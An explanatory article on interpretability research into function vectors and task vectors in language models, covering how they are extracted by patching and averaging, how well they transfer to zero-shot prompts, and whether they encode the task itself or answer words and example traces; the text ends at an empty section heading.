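# Function vectors and task vectors: does a language model represent its task separately from its input?

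## What does it mean for a model to hold a task apart from its input?

A task vector, or function vector, is a list of numbers that researchers copy from a running language model and that represents the task the model is performing, such as giving the opposite of a word. If they insert it into another run of the same model, where the prompt contains a new word but no instruction or examples, the model will often perform the task on that word. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) described this effect independently. Their results suggest that a model keeps the task apart from its input, though whether that is right depends a good deal on what "apart" means.

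A language model answers "cold" when asked for the opposite of "hot", "chaud" when asked for the French, and "HOT" when asked for capitals. The word and the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) are the same each time, so something else inside the model must differ.

The *task set* is the state that determines what the model does with an input, for example "give the opposite". The *input content* is the word, sentence or set of facts the model does this to, in this case "hot". (Experimental psychologists would call it the stimulus.) The three answers don't prove that the model contains a task set that could be extracted. It might have one internal state for "hot, opposite wanted" and an unrelated one for "tall, opposite wanted", with no shared part that represents "opposite".

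### The machinery

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, and it updates that vector in a series of steps, the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: every layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. Todd and colleagues write the update at the last token as

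$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that processes each position on its own. The terms $a_{\ell j}$ are the outputs of the layer's attention heads, the components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-J, the smallest model that Todd and colleagues used, has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

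Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so different layers can write to different directions without disturbing one another. As Elhage and colleagues point out, what a layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it. A task and a word could therefore sit in the same vector, at the same position, and still be separate in the sense that changing one leaves the other alone. This kind of separation doesn't require a distinct "task region" in the model.

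Most of the experiments give the model its task through examples. The prompt "big → small, fast → slow, hot →" leads the model to answer "cold", while "big → grand, fast → rapide, hot →" leads it to answer "chaud". This is called in-context learning because the model performs a task demonstrated by examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. The last item, "hot", is the query. A zero-shot prompt contains a query but no examples, and in these experiments it usually has no instruction either, just "hot →". Such a prompt doesn't specify the task, so if the model answers "cold" after a researcher inserts a vector, the task must have come from that vector.

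### Reading a task out and putting one in

Researchers have two main ways to look for a task inside the model, and they give different kinds of evidence.

A linear probe is a direction in activation space that a researcher fits to read off some property. One could record activations from many prompts, label each prompt "opposite" or "French", and fit a direction that tells them apart. If the probe works on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes the tasks, but this is only a correlation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the probe and the model are disconnected, so a good probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The probe may also track a different property from the one intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that may succeed mainly because the activations encode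 which word is present, and words correlate with categories. A probe for "French" might likewise be picking up the accents and letter patterns of the example answers.

Activation patching intervenes. The researcher replaces or adds to an internal activation during a run and sees what changes in the output. With "hot" it might go like this:

1. Run the model on the opposites prompt and save the residual stream at the final arrow, after some middle layer.
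2. Run the model on the French prompt, but overwrite the residual stream at the same place with the saved one.
3. Check whether "cold" has gained on "chaud".

The researcher changes only that activation in the second run, so any change in the answer is an effect of the patch. A probe alone cannot provide this causal evidence.

Probing a model and intervening on its activations can give different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with patching in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction in places where probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into separate features. Removing features that both the probe and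 the model relied on flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a successful patch locates only the difference between the two prompts. The two prompts above differ in both task and answer language, so a shift from "chaud" to "cold" could reflect either. Restoring a behaviour in a run that lacked it tests whether an activation is sufficient, while breaking a behaviour in a run that had it tests whether the activation is necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, if two heads each carry the task on their own, patching in either one will restore the behaviour, but knocking out just one will have no effect.

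There is also a limit to what a successful insertion explains. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count it as evidence of causal influence, but caution that an inserted vector may act on several features at once, or through pathways the model would not normally use.

### Four senses of "separate"

Hendel and colleagues state the strong form of the idea as an equation. Write $T$ for the model, $S$ for the examples and $x$ for the query. The claim is that

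$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

In words, one part of the computation, $\mathcal{A}$, turns the examples into a vector without using the query, and another part, $f$, applies that vector to the query without using the examples again. The architecture does not guarantee this, since attention heads in any layer can read both the examples and the query. The model could instead do something like nearest-neighbour matching, where it finds the example most similar to "hot" and adapts that example's answer.

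Even if the equation holds roughly, "the task is separate from the input" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different test.

The weakest is *transfer*, which means that the vector induces the task on inputs it was not taken from. A researcher can test this by taking a vector from opposites prompts that never mention "hot" and inserting it into "hot →". The answer "cold" is evidence of transfer. The test fails if the model answers as it would have without the vector, or if it produces "small" because the vector held an answer from the examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) sets a sensible standard for success over many inputs. Accuracy with the vector should beat accuracy with the zero-shot prompt and come close to accuracy with the examples.

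*Invariance* means that the vector itself, rather than the model's answer, should be the same whatever examples, wording or format it came from. To test this, one could extract the "opposite" vector from several lists of word pairs, from a multiple-choice version and from a French version, and compare the results. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. High similarity throughout is evidence that the model holds the task apart from its input. Grouping by format is evidence against this, for example if "opposite, multiple choice" is closer to "translate, multiple choice" than to "opposite, open-ended".

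Testing for *independent control* requires two interventions. If we change the task from giving antonyms to translating into French but keep the input "hot", the answer should change from "cold" to "chaud". If we instead change "hot" to "tall" inside the model and keep the antonym task, the answer should change from "cold" to "short". The claim fails if either intervention also affects the other variable. For example, the switch to French might yield "grand" because the new vector also encodes a word from its own examples.

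*Stable input encoding* means that changing the task leaves the representation of the same input unchanged. One can test this by comparing the activations at the token "hot" under the three tasks. If they match, the model encodes the word the same way each time and then uses that encoding differently for each task. If "give the opposite" strengthens the part of the representation that concerns temperature while "write in capitals" strengthens the part that concerns spelling, the task changes how the model encodes the word.

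A model can easily pass this last test by accident. Attention in these models runs only from a token to earlier ones, so in the prompt "hot: give the opposite", the activations at "hot" cannot depend on the instruction that follows. The test is informative only when the task comes first. Even then, the activations cannot stay the same at every position, because the final position must differ for the model to give different answers.

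### Why one can hold while another fails

The effect a vector has when transferred to new prompts is poor evidence that the vector itself is invariant, because later layers can turn very different vectors into the same answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors drive the task, yet those for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. They also built vectors from a different set of heads, chosen because their outputs resembled one another across formats, and these vectors had minimal effect in zero-shot prompts. They note that other researchers have often taken transfer as a sign that the vector encodes the concept itself, but on this evidence that inference is mistaken.

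Transfer also doesn't show that the task and input can be controlled independently. A zero-shot prompt contains no competing task, so a vector that works there may still fail to override examples of a different task. Nor does inserting a task test whether one can change the input without changing the task.

Independent control could also hold without stable input encoding, because a model might process the input afresh each time the task changes. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) report something close to this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*. They gave two models statements about which points in a small graph were connected, with an instruction to read one of the statements. Adding a vector at an early layer made the models read a different statement while the written instruction stayed the same, and the same attention heads then responded to different facts. Changing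 the task therefore also changed how the models later handled facts that had stayed the same. But because these measurements are of heads at the final position, they do not settle whether the encoding of each fact at its own tokens changed.

Conversely, the model might represent "hot" identically under all three tasks but gather the task piecemeal from many example tokens, so no single patch would switch the task.

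Brain researchers face the same ambiguity. People usually see a stimulus and find it relevant to their task together, so a signal that accompanies both could reflect either. One such signal is the P3b, a positive wave at the scalp that begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus and is large when the stimulus matters to the task.

### Two things called "task vector"

The term had another meaning first. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used it for a difference between two sets of model weights:

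$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the weights of a pre-trained model and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ the weights after further training on a task. Adding $\tau$ to a model's weights, or subtracting it, produces a new model. The altered weights then apply to every input, though subtracting a vector changed behaviour little on tasks other than the one it came from. When Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

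Hendel and colleagues knowingly borrowed the name "task vector" for an activation. They take their vector from the residual stream during a single run, and inserting it doesn't change the weights. The notation can also be confusing, because Hendel and colleagues write $\theta$ for the activation vector, while Ilharco and colleagues use $\theta$ for weights. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* writes $\tau$ for the activation kind. Todd and colleagues avoid the clash by using the name "function vector" for a sum of average outputs from a few attention heads.

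The two kinds of task vector are mathematically related. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that running a transformer block with a context gives the same output as running it without the context but with suitably changed weights. However, this change depends on the query, and the model never computes it. A weight-space task vector is one fixed change for all inputs, so results about it are not evidence on whether a running model holds the task "give the opposite" apart from the input "hot".

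## How are task vectors and function vectors found, and what do they do when inserted?

A prompt with examples also contains a query, so a vector copied from it could carry both the task and the query. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues dealt with this by putting a throwaway query in the prompt, while Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts with different queries. Both groups then inserted the resulting vector into prompts without examples and counted how often the model answered correctly.

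### A vector from a single prompt

To test their equation $T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$, Hendel and colleagues split the run in two at some layer $L$, so that the layers up to $L$ build the task vector and the later layers apply it. For antonyms, the procedure looks like this:

1. Give the model some examples and a dummy query, such as "big → small, fast → slow, tall →". After layer $L$, copy the residual stream at the last arrow.
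2. Start a new run on "hot →" alone. At layer $L$, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the copied vector.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the answer.

The first prompt doesn't include "hot", so the vector can't contain any information about it. The second prompt has no examples for the later layers to use. Overwriting also deletes any information about "hot" already stored at the arrow, so the later layers have to get the word from its own position. If the model answers "cold", it has combined the task from the first run with the word from the second, but if it answers "short", the vector has carried over the dummy query as well as the task.

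Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, covering letter manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge. They used three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J, which have between 28 and 60 layers. They chose the layer $L$ that gave the highest accuracy on a development set, which was a similar intermediate layer in all the models. At that layer, the patched runs kept about 80–90% of the models' accuracy with the examples in the prompt. The query alone gave only 10–20% without a patch.

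Results varied a lot between tasks. LLaMA 13B gave the right antonym 19% of the time from the query alone, 74% with the vector and 80% with the examples. Pythia 12B was better at naming the next letter of the alphabet with the vector (96%) than with the examples (76%). On English to French, the vector raised Pythia 2.8B's score only from 16% to 28%, compared with 60% with the examples. A few high scores with the vector are uninformative. For example, LLaMA 30B already named the first letter in a list 96% of the time without the vector or any examples.

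Hendel and colleagues tested how much the vector depended on the particular prompt by making 50 vectors for each task with LLaMA 7B, changing both the examples and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, but they weren't identical. Because the examples and the dummy query changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the variation within a task came from the dummy query.

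### When the vector and the examples disagree

When a prompt has no examples, nothing in it conflicts with the vector. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the prompt demonstrated one task and the patched vector came from another. They paired tasks that take the same kind of input but require different outputs. For example, the prompt might show verbs with their past tenses ("go → went"), while the vector came from a prompt that showed verbs with their -ing forms ("go → going").

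| Task shown in the prompt | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last in list | First in list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | -ing form | 96% | 95% |

The examples stayed in the prompt, so after the patch the later layers could still have attended to "go → went" and recovered the original task. In most cases, though, the model performed the task encoded in the vector. Hendel and colleagues conclude that once the vector is in place, the model relies mainly on it rather than on the examples.

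The list pair is the weakest evidence of the three because the seven models often named the first item anyway, doing so in 30% to 96% of cases when they saw only the query. A similar default can't explain the other two results, because the models almost never produced upper-case letters or -ing forms without a vector or examples. Three pairs is a small sample, though, and Hendel and colleagues report only how often the patched model followed the vector. When it didn't, it may have followed the examples or made a mistake.

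This test also goes beyond transfer. It covers half of independent control, since it changes the task but never the query inside the model.

### A vector built from attention heads

Todd and colleagues started with a similar method. They averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts, then added the average to GPT-J's residual stream at layer 12 while the model processed a new word without examples. The model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for the attention heads responsible, hoping to build a more effective vector from those heads alone.

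The first step is to record what each head normally writes during the task. For antonyms, they ran 100 prompts with ten word pairs each and averaged the output of every head at the final token. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$ and task $t$, this gives

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

where $P_t$ is the set of prompts. They kept only prompts on which the model ranked the correct answer highest.

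Next they spoiled the examples by shuffling the answers, as in "big → slow, fast → small, hot →". The prompt has the same words in the same format, but the pairs no longer show a consistent relationship. While the model processed such a prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact antonym prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ (here "cold") changed:

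$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = P\big(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.30 on the shuffled prompt and 0.35 after the replacement, the head's CIE on that prompt is 0.05.

They repeated this for every head on 25 shuffled prompts per task, and averaged over prompts and tasks to get the average indirect effect:

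$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and for GPT-J there were 18 tasks. Even the strongest head scored only about 0.053, so no single head accounts for the behaviour. Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448, called this set $\mathcal{A}$, and added up their average outputs:

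$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

This sum is the function vector. The ranking averages over all the tasks, so the antonym vector and the French vector come from the same ten heads and differ only in those heads' average outputs. Larger models needed more heads, up to 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, most of the chosen heads are in the early-middle layers, and at the final token they attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("small", "slow").

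To use the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, usually about a third of the way through the model:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

Hendel and colleagues replaced the residual stream, whereas Todd and colleagues added a vector to it, which keeps any information about the new word already at that position.

### What the function vector does in a new prompt

Todd and colleagues' main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They tested zero-shot prompts and prompts with shuffled examples, from which models can still guess some answers.

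| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model had already answered correctly with ten intact examples, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of its existing ability that the vector recovered. Accuracy was similar across all queries. Choosing the heads made a large difference, since adding the average of the whole residual stream at the same layer instead gave GPT-J only 9.5% accuracy on zero-shot prompts.

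On 34 further tasks, the vectors raised zero-shot accuracy to 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment, athletes' sports and lower-casing a first letter had little effect, although the model could do these tasks when given examples.

The vectors also worked in prompts that looked quite different from their source prompts. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from a question-and-answer layout and tested them in 20 other layouts, where GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%. They then tried ordinary sentences, adding the vector at the last token of the prompt and at each generated token. After *When I think of the word "x", it usually means*, GPT-J gave the antonym of x within five tokens 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Even when the sentence described x as "a synonym for" the next word, the vector raised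 the antonym rate from 2.4% to 52.7%. For example, GPT-J completed such a sentence about "injure" with "heal".

Some combinations worked much less well. After *When I think of x, I usually*, the past-tense vector reached only 16.1% and the French vector 19.0%. With the French vector, the model sometimes translated the word correctly and then continued the rest of the sentence in French, which the vector's examples had not shown.

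#### Why the layer matters

The vector has its largest effect when added in the early and middle layers. The effect falls sharply about two-thirds of the way through the model and is close to zero in the last layers. Todd and colleagues take this as evidence that the vector triggers further computation. If it only increased the probability of certain answer words, it should also work in the last layers, because the residual stream would carry the addition to the output from any layer.

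Antonyms provide a second argument. Suppose the vector $v$ worked by shifting the representation of a word to that of its opposite. It would then have to satisfy

$$\text{hot} + v = \text{cold}, \qquad \text{cold} + v = \text{hot}$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $2v = 0$, so $v$ would be zero and "hot" would equal "cold". A fixed shift therefore can't turn each word into the other, yet a fixed antonym vector works in both directions, so the layers after it must process different words differently. The same reasoning applies to any task that leads back to the starting item when repeated. Todd and colleagues extracted a "next item" vector that led GPT-J from "December" to "January" and from "z" to "a", where the unmodified model repeated the input.

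The effect also depends on the query. With the capital-city vector and the query "Syria", the log-probability of "Damascus" rose by 4.9, while that of "London" rose by 2.2. The vector can also make the right answer more likely without changing the model's top answer, which accuracy based on the top answer misses. With the French vector and "wolf", GPT-J answered incorrectly, but the log-probability of the beginning of "loup" rose by 6.3.

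Todd and colleagues could sometimes make a function vector for one task by adding and subtracting the vectors for others. They added the vectors for "copy the last item in a list" and "give the capital of the first item", then subtracted the one for "copy the first item". The result should make the model give the capital of the last item. In GPT-J it worked 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten ordinary examples of the task and 15% with a function vector extracted from such examples. The equivalent sum for French translation worked only 6% of the time. So the part of a task that selects an item can be separable from the part that transforms it, but the results vary greatly between tasks.

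### How much of the separation comes from the method?

Both procedures remove the query by design, so we can't conclude from these results that the model itself stores a vector for "give the opposite" with no trace of the query in it.

Averaging does this almost automatically. Imagine that an attention head's output on prompt $i$ has three parts:

$$a(p_i) = c + q_i + r_i$$

Here $c$ is common to all prompts for the task, $q_i$ comes from the query, and $r_i$ is everything else, including the particular examples. If $q_i$ and $r_i$ vary independently from prompt to prompt and are zero on average, the average over $N$ prompts approaches $c$, and the contribution of the other two parts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 prompts, that contribution is about a tenth of its typical size in a single prompt. This would happen even if $q_i$ made up most of the head's output on any one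 prompt, so averaging out the query does not show that the model's state lacks it during a normal run.

Averaging also keeps anything else that all the prompts share. If every query is a common English adjective, the vector may encode that fact along with the task of giving the opposite.

The dummy query keeps "hot" out of the vector, but it may put "tall" in. Hendel and colleagues also tried leaving the query out by preventing the arrow from attending to it, but this performed poorly. This may be because the model normally uses the query while it assembles the task, or because the blocked run was too unlike anything in the model's training, and the experiment doesn't show which.

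Averaging alone does not explain the transfer results. If the model had unrelated states for "hot, opposite wanted" and "tall, opposite wanted", $c$ would be close to zero and inserting the average would not make the model give opposites. Averaging is also not essential, since Hendel and colleagues take each vector from a single prompt and it still works on other queries.

*From Compression to Expression* (2025) compares the two approaches directly and reports that a task vector averaged over examples and queries consistently led to higher accuracy than individual vectors did. This is good evidence that the states share a task component, but it also implies that the state in any one run contains other material, which may interfere with the task component.

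A more recent procedure removes the query even more thoroughly. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) runs the model twice on each query $x_i$, once with the task in the prompt and once with the query alone, and averages the difference between the final-token states:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left( h^{(\ell)}_{\text{task},\,i} - h^{(\ell)}_{\varnothing,\,i} \right)$$

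The task can come from examples or from a written instruction. The subtraction cancels whatever "hot" contributes regardless of the task, but not content that arises only when the task and query are combined. If the model has already retrieved "cold" by layer $\ell$, "cold" remains in the difference for that query, and only the averaging dilutes it. The resulting vector works well for changing the task, but researchers can't use its lack of query content to argue that the model represents the task separately from the query.

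### Choosing the heads differently

A function vector is a plain sum, so every chosen head has equal weight. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) instead learns a weight for each head. It also builds a separate vector for each layer, rather than combining heads from many layers and inserting the result at one. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides task-sensitive heads into writers, which support the answer, and cancellers, which suppress it. A head can therefore respond strongly to the task and still not belong in the sum.

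Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, find the heads without shuffled prompts. Their method compares what a head writes during the task with what it would be expected to write in ordinary text. In their prompts the final token is a colon ("hot:"), so they need the head's expected output at a colon. They estimate it from a large sample of web text as

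$$\hat z_{:} = \sum_{k} P_{:k}\, v(c_k)$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens in the vocabulary. $P_{:k}$ is the average share of attention that the head pays from a colon to token $k$, $c_k$ is the average internal representation of that token, and $v(c_k)$ is what the head would write if it attended to that representation. They call this a mean-field estimate because it replaces the details of each context with averages. The task-specific part of the head's output is then

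$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task prompts}}[z_{:}] - \hat z_{:}$$

They pick the heads with the largest $r$ and add up those vectors. This takes one run of the model per task prompt. Todd and colleagues' method needs a separate patched run for every head on every shuffled prompt, or 448 runs per prompt in GPT-J.

Adler and colleagues varied which heads they used and whether they subtracted the expected output, and tested all four combinations on Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the share of 120 zero-shot queries per task that the model answered correctly. "Patching" means they chose the heads by average indirect effect.

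| Task | Patching heads, plain average | Patching heads, expected output subtracted | Mean-field heads, plain average | Mean-field heads, expected output subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Capital city | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country's language | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country's currency | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

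Neither way of choosing heads is better overall. The heads chosen by patching worked for capital cities and currencies, where the mean-field heads failed almost completely, but the mean-field heads did better on French. Subtracting the expected output helped a great deal with the patching heads but slightly lowered most scores with the mean-field heads. In GPT-J, on three tasks, Adler and colleagues found no reliable difference between the heads they selected and the ten that Todd and colleagues had published.

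The score also depends on how researchers insert the vector. The results in the table come from adding a single summed vector at one layer. When Adler and colleagues instead added each head's contribution at that head's own layer, average accuracy rose from 44% to 57%, and the best result for French rose from 38% to 71%. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a vector doesn't encode the task, since the same information may work if inserted differently.

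With the vector for capital cities inserted, GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, answered all 120 test queries with a capital, but almost never with the capital of the country in question. The vector made the model give the right kind of answer, but did not get it to apply the relation to the query. A test that only checked whether the model named a capital would have counted this as a complete success.

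### What transfer leaves undecided

These experiments show that, for a range of short tasks, a model can apply a task to a word that wasn't used to make the vector. They also show that these models can answer without attending to the most similar example, because the zero-shot prompts contain no examples.

Patching and the mean-field method don't identify a single place where the model keeps the task. In Gemma-2-2B, each method selected ten heads, and only two or three were in both groups. The patching heads were mostly in layers 12 to 15 and the mean-field heads in layers 6 to 9, yet vectors from either group could make the model produce antonyms. One group might pass the task on to the other, or both might carry partly redundant versions of it. Successful insertion shows that a vector is sufficient to produce the task behavior, but several different vectors can be sufficient for the same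 task.

Transfer also doesn't show how the vector represents the task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector arises as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, inserting it might be more like showing the model one blended example than giving it a rule. Both accounts predict that "hot →" will produce "cold", so a zero-shot test can't distinguish them.

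There is also a question about what a fixed vector leaves out. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, work out exactly how examples change the output of an attention head. The output is a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and the weights add up to 1. One can split it into a part from the examples and a part from everything else:

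$$u = w\,u' + b$$

In this equation, $u'$ is what the head would write if it couldn't attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of attention that remains on the other tokens, and $b$ is what the head takes from the examples. The examples therefore add content ($b$) and also reduce, through $w$, how much the head takes from the rest of the prompt, including the query. Adding a function vector can imitate only the first effect.

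Both $w$ and $b$ can vary with the query, since a head's attention depends on what the current position contains. Xiong and colleagues found that both were quite stable across queries for the same task, which supports the idea of a shared task component. They therefore averaged each one and applied the averages to new zero-shot prompts. The averages are fixed, but their effect still depends on the input because $w$ multiplies the head's current output.

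They compared this method with task vectors, function vectors and two other methods on eight tasks, using Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their method performed best overall. Fixed vectors already recovered much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks such as translation and upper-casing, but they fell short on tasks that required several steps of reasoning over the input. The 2023 experiments tested mostly short answers to short queries, where a single vector is most likely to be enough.

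## Does the vector hold the task itself, or traces of the examples, answers and format?

A function vector for antonyms comes from a model reading particular words in a particular layout. It may make the model answer "cold" to "hot" because it represents "give the opposite". But it might instead hold a set of likely answers, a blend of the example word pairs, or features of the layout. Any of these would count against invariance, because the vector would then change with the answers, examples or format.

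### Answer words

In its final step, a language model compares the residual stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities. Todd and colleagues applied this step directly to their function vectors to see which tokens each one favoured. The top five tokens for the capital-city vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The past-tense vector favoured past-tense verbs, and the plural vector favoured plural nouns. But the French vector produced meaningless fragments, and the antonym vector produced "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest opposition but aren't a list of likely answers.

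So some vectors do contain answer words. To find out whether the words alone explain the effect, Todd and colleagues took the 100 most probable tokens for each vector and searched for a new vector that gave those tokens the same probabilities:

$$\hat v_{k} = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k,\, D(v)\big)$$

Here $D(v)$ is the set of token probabilities that $v$ produces, and $Q_k$ is the original vector's probabilities restricted to its top $k$ tokens. CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when $D(v)$ matches $Q_k$. They inserted the rebuilt vectors into zero-shot prompts, then repeated the test using all 50,000 or so tokens.

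| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors matched the target probabilities almost exactly, but most of the 100-token versions barely worked. Capital cities were the main exception, perhaps because a country's name already makes its own capital more likely than other capitals. The last column is weaker evidence about answer words, because a function vector has only a few thousand entries and matching its scores for 50,000 tokens comes close to copying it.

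*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared what function vectors can make a model do with what the *logit lens* can read from it. The logit lens applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. In 58, both the vector and the lens succeeded more than 10% of the time. In ten, the vector worked but the lens almost never found the right answer among its top ten tokens at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. With capital cities on Llama 3.1 8B, the vector reached 88.0% accuracy while the lens peaked at 5.6%.

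These lens readings come from runs without the vector, so they show that a vector can bring out an answer that wasn't visible beforehand. In the capital-city case, the lens still showed the answer at most 7.8% of the time after Nadaf inserted the vector. Part of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering counted as a success if the capital appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens covers only the next one. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the steered model was probably naming the capital a few tokens later.

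Nadaf's other test is more relevant to whether the vectors contain answers. He applied the final step to the vectors and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any query in the task. The average was between 0.3% and 3.5%, depending on the model, and it was near zero even for tasks where the vectors worked over 90% of the time. This is stronger evidence against the answer-word explanation than Todd and colleagues' results, but Nadaf's vectors are different. Each one is the average activation with examples minus the average without them, and even the prompts without examples named the task, as in "The capital of France is". The subtraction may have removed answer words that this phrase had already made more likely. Such a vector might also only strengthen a task the prompt already specifies.

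### Knowing the possible answers and choosing the right one

A vector might also represent what kind of answer to give without representing how to choose one. For example, with the capital-city vector, GPT-2 small always named a capital but almost never the right one. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked separately for attention heads responsible for *task recognition* and *task learning*. If the examples label film reviews as "positive" or "negative", task recognition means working out that the answer must be one of those two words, and task learning means working out which one fits the review.

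They scored each head's output $a$ at the final token in two ways. Let $u_y$ be the stored vector for label $y$, and let $P$ project onto the subspace that the label vectors span. Then

$$\mathrm{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \mathrm{TL} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label. A head has a high recognition score (TR) if its output lies strongly in the direction of the labels in general. It has a high learning score (TL) if, within that subspace, its output favours the correct label over the others.

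On seven classification datasets, Yang and colleagues disabled the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama 3 8B. Disabling the recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but lowered accuracy by about 30%. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no mapping to learn, disabling the learning heads made little difference. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads mattered much less. This suggests that the recognition heads depend on the particular answer words and don't represent sentiment classification in the abstract.

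The researchers then made task vectors from each set of heads. In zero-shot classification, the vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level the model reached with examples, while those from learning heads had a weaker effect. The recognition vector doesn't need to contain the mapping from inputs to answers, because a model restricted to the answers "positive" and "negative" can already pick the one that fits. But the comparison may understate the learning heads' role. Their output favours "positive" for some queries and "negative" for others, so combining many prompts into one vector could cancel much of it.

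The result reversed when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed list of answers. Vectors from the learning heads worked best on this task. High accuracy on a classification task is therefore weak evidence that a vector holds the whole task, and open-ended tasks such as antonyms are a better test.

### A blend of the examples

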